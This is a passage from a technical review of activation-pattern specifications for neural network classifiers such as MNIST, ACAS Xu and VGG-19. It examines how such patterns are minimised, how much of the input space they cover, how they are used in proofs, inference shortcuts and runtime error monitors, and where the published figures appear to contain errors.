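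Part of the improvement may come from a weak starting point. The starting pattern for the digit 1 covers 70% of the test images, while the pattern for 1 that Marabou proved over the whole input space in 2023 covered 84%. It isn't clear why they differ.

The results for the other seven digits are hard to use. The published figures for 2 and 7 repeat many of those for 0, including 480 neurons and a recall of 98.78%. Those for 3 and 8 repeat figures for 1, and those for 5 and 9 repeat figures for 4. Only the digit 6 has some values of its own. The repeated figures are presumably copying errors, so the evidence for MNIST comes mainly from the digits 0, 1 and 4.

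Geng and colleagues don't report running times. If each call is a single query, the 751 calls for the digit 0 could take up to 63 hours.

### Freeing neurons in random batches

The sampling method, STOCHCOARSEN, frees many neurons at once. In each round, it keeps each remaining constraint with probability θ and drops the rest. If the solver proves the property for the resulting pattern, the method continues from there. If not, it draws a new sample from the previous pattern. It stops once the pattern shrinks to a target size s.

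The choice of θ is a trade-off between large steps and frequent success. Suppose that s particular constraints are sufficient for the proof. A sample keeps all of them with probability θˢ. With θ = 0.5 and s = 31, that would happen about once in two billion attempts. Geng and colleagues therefore set

θ = e^(−1/s),

which makes θˢ equal to 1/e, or about 37%, for every s. A round then succeeds after about 2.7 attempts on average, but each successful round frees only a small share of the neurons.

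They prove that the expected number of calls is at most about e·s·ln n + s + 1, where n is the size of the starting pattern. This bound is useful only if s is much smaller than n. If ten of 751 constraints were sufficient, the bound would be about 190 calls, a quarter of what the exhaustive method needs. For s = 480, the size that the exhaustive method reached for the digit 0, the bound is about 9,100 calls, twelve times what the exhaustive method needs.

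In practice the method did far better than this bound. For the digit 0 it freed 219 neurons in 33 calls, whereas with s = 480 the formula for θ would free only one or two neurons per round. This is probably because the calculation considers only one sufficient set of constraints, while the real pattern contains many. A large random batch can break one sufficient set and leave another intact.

The target size s is also unknown in advance, so Geng and colleagues describe a way of adjusting θ during the search. They write θ = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)) and update λ after each call:

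λ ← λ − η(V − 1/e),

where η is a step size and V is 1 if the proof succeeded and 0 if it failed. A success lowers θ, so the next batch is larger, and a failure raises it. The two effects balance when 37% of attempts succeed.

The patterns that this method found are proved, but 33 solver calls can't show that a pattern with 532 constraints is minimal. To show that a constraint is necessary, the solver has to find a counterexample that violates it and satisfies all the others. Each counterexample shows this for only one constraint, so a full check would need 532 of them.

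Geng and colleagues say in summary that the method keeps 1.1 times as many neurons as the exhaustive one and needs 5% of the solver calls. That describes the MNIST results well, but on the breast cancer network the method kept 1.4 times as many neurons and needed almost half as many calls.

### Guessing essential neurons from adversarial examples

The optimistic method, OPTADVPRUNE, first guesses which constraints to keep, and only then calls the solver to check the guess. To make the guess, it runs two standard attacks, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which change inputs from the dataset until the network misclassifies them. It then compares each adversarial example with the starting pattern and keeps every constraint that the example violates. Constraints that no example violates become free.

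Geng and colleagues explain the idea with a network of four neurons. Suppose that ⟨1, 0, \*, 1⟩ is a valid pattern and that an adversarial example has the signature ⟨1, 0, 1, 0⟩. The two differ only on the fourth neuron, so the constraint on that neuron has to stay, because removing it would make the pattern cover the adversarial example. If the valid pattern is ⟨1, 1, \*, 1⟩ instead, the example violates the constraints on the second and fourth neurons. Either constraint alone would exclude it, but the method doesn't determine which one the proof needs, so it keeps both.

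If the solver can't prove the resulting pattern, the method generates more adversarial examples and adds the constraints that they violate. On the breast cancer network, the solver proved the first guess for class 0, and class 1 took three calls. The MNIST patterns took between 15 and 21 calls. Saving solver calls this way makes the patterns cover fewer inputs. For the digit 4, the method removed the constraints on only 13 of 712 neurons.

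Geng and colleagues use the term "essential" for the neurons the method looks for. They describe an essential neuron as one that can't be freed in any minimal pattern, which suggests that every minimal pattern contains it. Their formal definition is weaker, because it includes every neuron that appears in at least one minimal pattern. In the toy network, the signature of (1, −1) contains two minimal patterns for class 1, {b₁ on} and {a₁ on, a₂ off}. By the formal definition, a₁, a₂ and b₁ are all essential, although each is missing from one of the two patterns.

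They also describe the method's output as a reliable upper bound on the essential neurons. The number of neurons in the output does limit the size of a minimum pattern, since once the solver has proved a pattern with 61 constraints, a minimum pattern can't need more than 61. But the output can leave out essential neurons. Suppose the method starts from the signature of (1, −1) in the toy network and finds only the adversarial example (4, 3). That input violates the constraints on a₂, b₁ and b₂, so the method keeps those three and frees a₁. The result is valid, but it includes b₂, which no minimal pattern needs, and lacks a₁, which is essential by the formal definition.

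This also happened in the experiments. For class 0 of the breast cancer network, the 61 neurons include only 25 of the 31 in the exhaustive method's pattern. The six missing neurons should count as essential, assuming the time limit didn't leave unnecessary neurons among the 31. The guess is still better than a random choice of 61 of the 102 neurons, which would include about 19 of the 31.

### Unverified patterns for VGG-19

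The optimistic method can also run without a solver, so Geng and colleagues could try it on VGG-19, a large network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet dataset. They studied only the fully connected layers near the output, which have 8,192 neurons, and the five classes with the most images. Each class had about 1,000 training images and 350 test images. They did not formally verify any of the resulting patterns because their solver could not handle a network of this size.

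| Class | Neurons at the start | Neurons kept | Recall at the start | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box turtle | 1,978 | 1,863 | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Labrador retriever | 691 | 661 | 39.6% | 41.3% |
| Acorn squash | 1,003 | 823 | 29.2% | 25.7% |
| Confectionery | 878 | 845 | 33.8% | 23.1% |
| Stone wall | 971 | 865 | 31.5% | 39.6% |

The method removed between 4% and 18% of the constraints, so most of the starting pattern remains. Freeing neurons cannot lower recall, because every input that followed the starting pattern still follows the smaller one. Yet the table reports lower recall for acorn squash and confectionery. Either the table contains errors or the smaller patterns are not parts of the starting ones.

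The published results also include a "gradient search" that keeps between 256 and 611 neurons and reaches a recall of 44% to 87%. Geng and colleagues don't explain how it works, and its patterns are also unproved.

They offer two kinds of evidence in place of a proof. One uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed most to a class score. When they masked all neurons in the fully connected layers that were not in the pattern, the heat maps hardly changed. Patterns for other classes highlighted different parts of the image. These results suggest that the chosen neurons are relevant to the class. But masking neurons alters the network, and a rule is about the intact network. Different heat maps also don't rule out an input that follows the patterns of two classes at once.

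The other test used adversarial examples. Geng and colleagues selected images that the network classified correctly and that followed the pattern for their class, which on average was true of 40% of the training images. They generated 100 adversarial examples for each image, and none followed the pattern.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds. The patterns reject about 60% of ordinary training images, so it is not surprising that they also reject unusual ones. The test also used the same two attacks that had determined which constraints to keep. Most importantly, these attacks search for any misclassified image near the original, whether or not it follows the pattern. An attack that searched for misclassified images that do follow the pattern would be a harder test, because a solver searches for the same kind of counterexample.

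## How much of the input space the proved regions cover

Proving a rule doesn't show how large its region is. Geng and colleagues point out that computing the exact volume is at least NP-hard, and that non-convex regions can make it even harder. Researchers instead count the known inputs that follow the pattern, fit a box inside its region, estimate the volume, or look for the largest radius around a reference input at which a proof still succeeds. The same pattern can look large by one measure and tiny by another.

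### Support in the 2019 patterns

Support is the easiest measure to obtain because it only requires running the network on a dataset. The 22 closed MNIST patterns from the previous section have a median support of only about 36 training images.

The layer patterns that Gopinath and colleagues mined from the same network cover far more:

| Digit | Hidden layer | Neurons constrained | Support | Training images of the digit |
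|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 5,333 | 5,923 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 3,402 | 6,131 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3,078 | 5,842 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 3,075 | 5,421 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 5,145 | 5,918 |

If nearly all the supporting images really show the digit in question, these patterns have a recall of between 53% and 90%.

The same list contains two figures that are almost certainly wrong. It lists a support of 19,962 for a second pattern for the digit 0 and 18,735 for a pattern for the digit 1, but the training set has only 5,923 zeros and 6,742 ones. If both rules were true with these supports, the network would misclassify at least 26,000 images, or 43% of the training set. Both patterns also constrain neurons in two layers, although the list is meant for layer patterns.

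On ACAS Xu, support depends on the advisory. The fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" covers 28% of the dataset. For the other advisories, the largest support in that layer is 120 inputs for weak left, 1,324 for weak right, 2,097 for strong left and 2,133 for strong right. These supports are smaller partly because the dataset contains far fewer turning advisories. But the largest pattern for each turning advisory also covers only 3% to 17% of the inputs covered by all of that advisory's patterns together.

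Support also depends on how the data were collected. Sampling one part of the input space twice as densely would roughly double the support of the patterns there without changing their regions. Low support therefore doesn't prove that a region is small. The 3,600 closed patterns that Gopinath and colleagues proved for ACAS Xu have an average support of only 1.5 inputs, yet some of these patterns have regions that span wide ranges of distance and speed.

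### Recall over all ten digits

The best-known coverage figure for activation patterns is 84%. In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Geng and colleagues present it as the share of MNIST data that a verified pattern recalls. It applies only to the digit 1, which has the highest recall of the ten digits at δ = 0.99. Adding up their counts for all ten digits gives the following totals for the 10,000 test images:

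| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Recall | Lowest and highest digit | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 97.5% | 95.8% (9), 99.0% (1) | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 78.2% | 71.5% (8), 84.5% (1) | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 29.2% | 19.7% (8), 40.2% (1) | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 7.8% | 2.7% (5), 14.0% (7) | 0 |

Most of this recall comes from patterns that have not been proved. The whole-space proof for the digit 1 covers 959 images, or 9.6% of the test set. Reaching 78% would require proofs for the other nine patterns for δ = 0.99, and at least one of those rules is false for the four-layer network. Marabou found an input that follows the pattern for 9 but that the network classifies as a 4. The patterns for δ = 1 have the highest recall, but Marabou found counterexamples to the rules for 0, 1, 7 and 9.

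The last column counts matches, and at δ = 1 one image can match several patterns for other digits. At δ = 0.99 no input can follow two patterns, so the 24 matches are 24 different images. Each is either an error by the network or a counterexample to the rule. The paper also shows a test image labelled 7 that matches the verified pattern for 1, although its table lists no images of other digits for that pattern at δ = 0.99.

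The later patterns with fewer neurons have much better recall. The exhaustive method's patterns for 0, 1 and 4 together match about 3,044 of the 3,097 test images of those digits, which is 98% of them and 30% of the whole test set. The proofs may not cover all of these images, because Geng and colleagues accept a pattern as a specification if its rule holds either throughout its region or only within an L∞ ball around a reference input. They describe their goal as global robustness but don't state which condition they used for these patterns. If they checked only the ball, a test image can match the pattern and still lie outside the area where the rule was proved.

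Recall is the most relevant of these measures if future inputs resemble the test set. It gives no information about kinds of input the test set lacks, such as digits from a different scanner or an attacker's images.

### The largest box inside a region

A box can describe part of a region in terms that engineers understand, as ranges of distance, angle and speed. Linear programming can find such a box for a closed pattern.

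Gopinath and colleagues describe a box of inputs with two variables per coordinate, loᵢ and hiᵢ, for the ends of its range. For a neuron to be off throughout the box, w·x + b ≤ 0 must hold at every point. It is enough to check the corner where the left-hand side is largest, which has each coordinate with a positive weight at its upper end and each coordinate with a negative weight at its lower end. For a neuron that is on, it is enough to check the opposite corner, where the left-hand side is smallest. Each neuron therefore adds a single inequality to a linear program, which maximises the sum of the widths, hiᵢ − loᵢ.

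One of the resulting boxes for ACAS Xu covers all situations in which

- the intruder is between 13,670 and 25,541 feet away,
- its bearing is between 1.87 and 2.19 radians,
- its heading relative to the drone is between −3.14 and −3.13 radians,
- the drone flies at 571 to 811 feet per second, and
- the intruder flies at 600 to 943 feet per second.

The network provably advises "clear of conflict" everywhere in this box, which contains infinitely many situations.

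However, most of the published boxes have zero volume because at least one quantity has a single fixed value. This is true of 18 of the 20 boxes for proved patterns that Gopinath and colleagues list in an appendix. The fixed quantity is often the intruder's relative heading, which is exactly −3.14 radians.

The method itself tends to produce flat boxes for two reasons. First, it keeps each box within the smallest and largest values among the supporting inputs, so a pattern with one supporting input produces a single point. For {a₁ on, a₂ off} in the toy network, these limits again leave only the line segment between the two supporting inputs. Second, it maximises the sum of the widths rather than their product.

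Removing the data limits wouldn't be enough to fix this. Suppose both toy inputs may range from −1 to 1. The pattern's region is then a triangle with an area of 1, a quarter of the square. The flat segment along the triangle's bottom edge has the largest sum of widths, 2, but no area. A box from −0.5 to 0.5 in x₁ and from −1 to −0.5 in x₂ has a sum of only 1.5 but fills half the triangle. Adding widths also mixes feet with radians. Unless the inputs are rescaled first, slightly widening the range of distances adds more to the sum than a full turn in heading.

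Even the largest box by volume that fits inside a high-dimensional region can miss almost all of it. One example is the diamond-shaped region of points whose coordinates' absolute values add up to at most 1. The largest box inside it fills half of the region in two dimensions, 3.8% in five, and a fraction of roughly 10⁻³³⁹ in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. Inner boxes are useful as readable examples of what a rule covers, but they can't show how large a pattern's region is when the inputs are images.

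### Estimated volume

Geng and colleagues also measure regions with a box, but their box may extend outside the region. They start from a training input near the centre of those that follow the pattern, choosing the one whose greatest L∞ distance to any of the others is smallest. They then use binary search to find how far they can move up and down along each coordinate separately before the input stops following the pattern. These distances give the widths of the box, and the product of the widths is the volume estimate.

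This is fast because it only requires running the network, but it tests the region only along lines through the starting point. The corners of the box can lie far outside the region. The toy triangle, with its true area of 1, shows how much the starting point matters:

- From (0, −1), x₁ can vary from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to 0, so the estimated area is 2.
- From (1, −1), x₁ can again vary from −1 to 1, but x₂ can't vary at all, so the estimated area is 0.

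These two inputs tie under the rule for choosing a starting point, because each is at distance 1 from the other. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a starting point in a corner would strongly bias the result.

For the diamond from the previous example, starting at the exact centre overestimates the volume by a factor of 2 in two dimensions, 120 in five and roughly 10¹⁹³⁰ in 784. The absolute estimates for images are therefore meaningless, and Geng and colleagues report only the ratio of the estimates before and after they remove neurons from a pattern. This ratio is more reliable if the two estimates have similar errors, which is not guaranteed.

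The table shows the estimated growth for the three removal methods described in the previous section:

| Network and class | Exhaustive | Sampling | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, class 0 | 10⁵ | 10³ | 10² |
| Breast cancer, class 1 | 10⁵ | 10² | 10² |
| MNIST, digit 0 | 10⁸ | 10⁵ | 10² |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 10⁶ | 10³ | 10² |
| MNIST, digit 4 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10² |

These factors are large mainly because they multiply small changes across many dimensions. For the digit 0, a factor of 10⁸ over 784 pixels means that the range per pixel grew by only 2.4% on average. The breast cancer data have 30 measurements per case, so a factor of 10⁵ means that the range per measurement grew by 47% on average. Per dimension, the breast cancer patterns therefore grew much more than the MNIST patterns, although their volume factors are smaller.

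A more basic problem is that images that mean nothing to a person fill nearly all of the volume of an image space. If a computer chooses all 784 pixels at random, the result looks like television static. An image of a handwritten digit, by contrast, is mostly dark background. Suppose an image can be a legible 1 only if 500 particular pixels around the stroke are below a tenth of full brightness. Images that meet this condition make up 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the space.

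A region can therefore grow in volume by a factor of 10⁸ without gaining any legible digits, or gain many with hardly any change in volume. For the digit 0, recall rose by a factor of only 1.4 when the estimated volume rose by a factor of 10⁸. Volume is more informative for a system like ACAS Xu, where most input combinations correspond to a possible encounter between two aircraft.

### Area for one aircraft advisory

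In an example for ACAS Xu, Geng and colleagues consider head-on encounters with no time left until the loss of vertical separation, after a previous advisory of "clear of conflict". With these values fixed, they can draw the area in which the network advises "weak left" and measure how much of it each kind of specification covers.

| Specification | Share of the weak-left area |
|---|---|
| L∞ balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
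| Separate patterns, each mined from one point and its neighbourhood | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern mined from the whole weak-left area | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after removing unnecessary neurons | 32.43% |

The last pattern covers almost eight times as much as the balls, but the comparison is uneven because the pattern was mined from points throughout the area, while the balls use only three points. More reference points would have produced more balls, which would have covered more of the area. With the same three points, patterns cover 1.8 to 2.5 times as much as the balls.

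Mining the pattern from more data gave the largest gain, raising coverage from 10.61% to 26.36%. Removing neurons then increased the area by 23%, far less than the estimated factors of 10⁵ and more for the other networks. A smaller increase is expected with only two dimensions to vary, since growth of about 11% in each gives 23% in area.

Even the widest pattern leaves out two thirds of the weak-left area. The area is irregular and not convex, and the neuron states in a single pattern have to exclude every other advisory. Several patterns together could cover more, as in the 2019 work, which used decision trees to find hundreds of patterns per advisory. The figures describe one slice of the input space for one advisory, so they can't be generalised to the whole network.

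### Radius with and without a pattern

Verification research usually reports the radius ε of the largest L∞ ball for which a solver can prove robustness. For MNIST, this radius is too small for the ball around one image of a digit to contain another image of the same digit. Geng and colleagues measured the distances between all pairs of images with the same label. In every class, even the closest pair was clearly further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition.

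This is largely because L∞ distance depends only on the pixel that differs most. Shifting a stroke sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white and bring the distance close to its maximum of 1, which helps explain why the test image of a 1 in the first section was so far from its closest training image. Geng and colleagues later reported that balls with a radius of 0.2 cover none of the MNIST test images.

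Combining a ball with a pattern allows proofs at larger radii. In 2023, Geng and colleagues selected seven of the competition's MNIST images on which the network was known not to be robust. They limited the search to inputs that also followed the pattern for the image's class. With the wide pattern for δ = 1 and a radius of 0.05, Marabou excluded all nine wrong digits for only one of the seven images. With the pattern for δ = 0.99, it excluded them for all seven images at the same radius and for six at a radius of 0.3. The exception was the 9 with the counterexample mentioned above, for which five other queries timed out.

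They repeated the experiment with seven CIFAR10 images. The table shows for how many of them the proof succeeded:

| Radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The count for a radius of 0.024 and δ = 0.95 is too low. Marabou timed out there on two images for which it had a proof at a radius of 0.12. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so those proofs also cover the smaller radius, and the true count is at least four.

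These proofs are weaker than the MNIST ones because each query excluded only one of the nine wrong classes, the next one in the dataset's numbering. For a photograph of a ship, for example, the proof rules out "truck" but not "aeroplane".

Geng and colleagues describe the increase in radius from 0.012 to 0.12 as making the input space 10³⁰⁷² times bigger, which is the ratio between the volumes of the two 3,072-dimensional balls. But the proof covers only the part of the ball that follows the pattern, and that part may be hardly larger than before. The toy network predicts class 1 everywhere in a ball around (0, −1) only if the radius is below 0.5. If the proof is limited to inputs that follow {a₁ on, a₂ off}, it succeeds at every radius because the pattern alone guarantees class 1, but the proved region never extends beyond a quarter of the plane.

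The reference image itself may lie outside the proved region, because Geng and colleagues' definition requires the network to classify the image correctly but doesn't require the image to follow the pattern. If no input in the ball follows the pattern, the statement is true but covers no inputs. This matters most for the tight patterns that made the CIFAR10 proofs possible. On MNIST, only 7.8% of the test images follow their pattern at δ = 0.90, and Geng and colleagues give no such figure for CIFAR10.

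Proving a larger radius with a pattern also doesn't replace an ordinary robustness proof. An ordinary proof guarantees that no small change to a given image can alter the network's answer. A proof with a pattern doesn't cover changes that switch a constrained neuron, and the adversarial examples that made these images fail the original test still exist.

### Approximating the set of inputs behind an output

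Another line of research works backwards from a postcondition on the network's output to its preimage, the set of all inputs whose outputs satisfy it. In the toy network, the preimage of "class 1 wins" is exactly the 158-degree wedge that {b₁ on} describes. For larger networks, a proved pattern usually describes only part of the preimage, so it is an under-approximation. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage and may also contain inputs that violate the postcondition.

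*The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) describes an exact algorithm that divides the set into pieces wherever an activation function changes its slope. The number of pieces is the bottleneck, so one way to save time is to continue with only one piece. In a ReLU network, this means choosing one combination of on and off states at each layer. The result is the region of a single signature, restricted to the inputs that satisfy the postcondition.

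The same work explains why a box around the preimage is usually useless. Preimages are generally unbounded, so the box must be too. The toy wedge extends without limit left, right, up and down, so the only box that contains it is the entire plane.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) builds an inner approximation of the preimage from many convex polyhedra that don't overlap. Its algorithm is "anytime", so a user can stop it at any point and have a valid result, which improves with more time. *PREMAP* (2024) presents a similar method for both low- and high-dimensional inputs. It replaces the network's nonlinear functions with linear bounds, which give a linear lower bound on a class's lead over the others. The inputs where this lower bound is positive form a polyhedron, and the class is certain to win on all of them. The method then divides the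 problem into smaller parts, where the bounds are tighter and the polyhedra fit the preimage more closely.

Preimage methods don't need a dataset to suggest candidates, and they produce explicit inequalities on the inputs. A pattern is more compact, since one list of neuron states can represent an enormous number of polyhedra. Mining also favours patterns in parts of the input space that contain data. This is an advantage for images, where a method that only maximises volume could spend most of its computing time on static. Geng and colleagues don't compare their patterns with preimage methods, so it is unclear which would cover more of the weak-left area in the same computing time.

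## Using patterns in other proofs, in faster inference and in runtime checks

If a proof relies on an activation-pattern rule as an intermediate step, that rule must itself be proved, because the proof fails if the rule is false. A rule that has only passed tests on data can be enough for a program that uses patterns to skip computation or to warn about doubtful answers. Such a program will sometimes be wrong, but its developers can measure how often on held-out inputs.

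### Splitting a proof at a layer pattern

A safety requirement for a network usually has the form "if the input satisfies A, the output satisfies B". A direct proof has to deal with all the layers at once. In 2019 Gopinath and colleagues split the work by choosing a layer pattern σ and proving two statements:

1. Every input that satisfies A follows σ.
2. Every input that follows σ satisfies B.

Together, the two statements imply the requirement. The first involves only the layers up to the one that σ constrains, so the solver can work on a smaller network. The second doesn't depend on A, so a single proof of it works for every requirement with the same B.

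In the toy network, let A be the square in which x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 0, and let B be "class 1 wins". An earlier section showed that the pattern {b₁ on} implies B. The neuron a₁ is on everywhere in the square. The weighted sum of b₁ is 0.5a₁ if a₂ is off and 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ if a₂ is on, and both are positive in the square. So b₁ is on for every input in the square, which means class 1 wins.

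The pattern {a₁ on, a₂ off} also implies B, but it can't serve as the intermediate step because it doesn't contain all of A. The input (1, 0) lies in the square but turns a₂ on. A suitable pattern has to contain all of A and still imply B.

### Three requirements for ACAS Xu

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three requirements for the aircraft network. Each demands the advisory "clear of conflict" throughout a region of inputs.

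| Requirement | Situations it covers | Direct proof | With patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder more than 55,947 feet away and almost stationary, drone at 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | Intruder 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, bearing at least 0.7 radians to either side, relative heading within 0.005 radians of −3.14, almost any speeds | Unfinished after 12 hours | Parallel jobs: about 1 hour for one batch, at most 2 hours 10 minutes for the other |
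| 3 | Intruder 36,000 to 60,760 feet away, bearing 0.7 to 3.14 radians, relative heading within 0.01 radians of −3.14, both aircraft fast | 5 hours | Parallel jobs: 6 minutes for one batch, at most 1 hour 30 minutes for the other |

For each of the three requirements, they mined patterns for "clear of conflict" in every layer and chose the pattern that the most data inputs in A follow. Each time, this was the fifth-layer pattern from the earlier sections.

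For the first requirement, all 195 of the dataset's inputs in A follow the pattern. An earlier section described the 5-minute proof of the second statement, which worked only for the strengthened pattern with 48 fixed neurons. Strengthening the pattern makes the second statement easier to prove but the first one harder, since none of the 48 neurons may switch anywhere in A. The solver still proved the first statement in 2 minutes, so at least those 195 inputs also follow the strengthened pattern.

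The same split was impossible for the other two requirements because no single pattern covered A. Only 5,276 of the 7,618 data inputs in A follow the fifth-layer pattern for the second requirement (69%), and 256 of 441 for the third (58%). Gopinath and colleagues therefore divided A into cases:

- For each data input in A that follows the fifth-layer pattern, they recorded the states of all neurons in the first five layers. Each distinct combination is a closed pattern. A separate solver job then proved the advisory for all inputs in A that follow that closed pattern.
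- They fitted a box inside the region of each closed pattern, divided the part of A outside the boxes into pieces, and ran a solver job for each piece.

Here the patterns determine how to divide the proof into cases and no longer serve as an intermediate statement.

The times for these two requirements are hard to compare with those of the direct proofs, because their jobs ran in parallel and the paper gives neither the number of jobs nor their total computing time. If the second batch started only after the first had finished, the second requirement took a little over 3 hours and the third just over an hour and a half. But the total computing time for the third requirement could be more than the 5 hours the direct proof took.

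It is also unclear how much the patterns contributed to the speed-up. Dividing A into a grid of small boxes would also give the solver smaller problems to solve in parallel, but the paper doesn't test this. As the previous section showed, most of the published boxes are flat, and a flat box removes no volume from A. If the boxes in these proofs were also flat, the second batch had to cover almost all of A without using any pattern. The clearest evidence for the method is therefore the proof of the first requirement, which was about four times faster than the direct proof.

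### Finding the inputs that matter for a decision

A similar proof can show which parts of an input are responsible for a decision. Gopinath and colleagues start from one input that follows a layer pattern and let its coordinates vary one at a time. They leave a coordinate free if the solver confirms that the pattern still holds for every value that coordinate can take.

They applied this to a second-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" with a support of about 51,700 inputs. With the intruder 48,608 feet away, at a bearing of −3.14 radians and a relative heading of −2.83 radians, the speeds of the two aircraft did not affect the network's output. Experts on the system confirmed this as a valid and previously unknown property of the network.

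The result guarantees the advisory only if the pattern implies that advisory. The paper describes a proof of this implication for only one layer pattern, the strengthened one in the fifth layer, so for the second-layer pattern the implication may be supported only by data.

### Skipping later layers

If a pattern in an early layer implies a class, a program can skip the remaining layers for inputs that match the pattern. It runs the network up to that layer, compares the neuron states with a list of patterns, and returns the class implied by a matching pattern. If none matches, it runs the remaining layers as usual. If the patterns have been proved to imply their classes, the program always returns the same class as the full network.

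Gopinath and colleagues tested it with the unproved patterns from the MNIST network with eight hidden layers, varying the threshold for a pattern's precision between 0.9 and 1. The patterns came from the third hidden layer, so an image that matches one skips the last five. The third layer is a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the previous layer's output.

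At a threshold of 0.98, inference took 22% less time, and accuracy on test images fell from 0.9943 to 0.9903. Errors rose from 57 to 97 per 10,000 images, an increase of 70%. Lower thresholds let in more patterns, which saved more time but reduced accuracy further. Patterns from the second max-pooling layer (the sixth hidden layer) had a smaller effect on both, since fewer layers remain to be skipped after it.

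These times come from a single processor core. The saving could be smaller on a graphics processor, which handles many images at once, because a batch takes about as long as its slowest image unless the program regroups the images still being processed.

### Warnings about unfamiliar activations

A classifier also gives an answer for inputs that are unlike anything in its training data. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed a monitor that recognises such inputs by their neuron states. It works alongside the finished network and doesn't change its answers:

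1. After training, run all the training images through the network again. For each correctly classified image, record which neurons in a layer near the output are on, and store this combination under the image's class.
2. Add every combination that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons.
3. When a new image arrives, look up its combination under the class that the network predicts. If it isn't there, issue a warning.

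With three neurons and γ = 1, for example, the stored combination "off, off, on" also admits the three combinations that differ from it in one place. With 40 neurons and γ = 2, each stored combination admits 820 others. Cheng and colleagues store these sets as binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure whose lookup time grows in proportion to the number of neurons. In practice, the diagrams can handle around 200 neurons. For larger layers, the monitor uses only the neurons that most influence the class score.

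Each stored combination is a layer pattern that fixes the state of every monitored neuron. Unlike the rules in the earlier sections, it guarantees nothing about the output. A match means only that some correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a similar combination.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a 40-neuron layer of an MNIST network that misclassifies 119 of 10,000 validation images. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

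| γ | Images flagged | Misclassified images among them | Share of the 119 errors detected | Share of correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

The network is far more likely to have misclassified a flagged image than an average one. At γ = 2, almost a third of the warnings are justified, compared with an overall error rate of 1.2%, but the monitor misses 100 of the 119 errors. At γ = 0, it detects more than two thirds of the errors but raises eight false alarms for every justified warning.

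The second test used a network that classifies German traffic signs. The monitor covered only stop signs and tracked a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. At γ = 3, it flagged 4.58% of the images, and 54.54% of those were misclassified. These percentages exactly fit a sample of 240 images, which would mean that the monitor flagged 11 images, 6 of them misclassified. At γ = 0, it flagged 79 images, 8 of them misclassified. Raising γ from 0 to 3 therefore cut false alarms from 71 to 5 and detected errors from 8 to 6, but these numbers are too small to estimate either rate reliably.

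In both tests, Cheng and colleagues measured the results on validation images, the same kind of data they recommend for choosing γ, so results on fresh images might be somewhat worse. The test images were ordinary digits and traffic signs, so the tests don't measure how well the monitor detects unfamiliar objects, such as the scooter in the paper's motivating example, which a network classifies as a car. Cheng and colleagues also tried the monitor on a system that identifies the car in front on a motorway, but they give no figures for it.

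They emphasise that every warning marks an activation pattern that differs by more than γ neurons from those of all correctly classified training images of the predicted class. The flagged answer can still be correct, as it was for most of the flagged digits.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes this kind of monitor alongside one that records the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training data. These ranges form a box in the layer's value space, and an input counts as familiar if its neuron values fall inside. The box can't be used to detect that two neurons are high at the same time when they never were in training. On/off combinations can, but they can't be used to detect that a neuron's value is a hundred times larger than it ever was in training.

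### Rules that predict errors

Cheng and colleagues' monitor learns only from correct answers, while the *Prophecy* tool can also learn from errors. When used as a monitor, *Prophecy* fits a decision tree at each of several layers to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. For a new input, each tree predicts "correct" or "incorrect", and the tool returns the majority prediction, or "uncertain" if there is a tie.

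The first implementation converted the trees into a list of rules and searched the list for every new input. In 2025 Gopinath and colleagues stored the trees themselves, so each input follows only one path in each tree. This reduced the time per check by about 70% on average.

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tested *Prophecy* as an error detector for the first time and compared it with two existing tools. Two of the study's four authors, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, had also developed *Prophecy*. The other tools work as follows:

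- **SelfChecker** estimates how the values in each layer are distributed over the training images of each class. For a new image, it finds the most probable class at each layer and raises an alarm if most of the selected layers disagree with the network's answer.
- **DeepInfer** works backwards from the output to derive conditions on the input. It decides whether to trust an answer by comparing the violations of these conditions with thresholds from validation data.

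The benchmarks were a CIFAR10 network with 80.45% accuracy and 29 small networks for tabular data, such as records of bank customers and diabetes patients. Only Prophecy ran on both kinds of data without changes. Pinconschi and colleagues had to modify DeepInfer for images and SelfChecker for tables.

Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP is the number of errors that a tool flags, FN the number it misses, FP the number of correct answers it flags, and TN the number it accepts, then

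MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The MCC is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for random guessing and −1 for a detector that is always wrong.

### A correction to the published comparison

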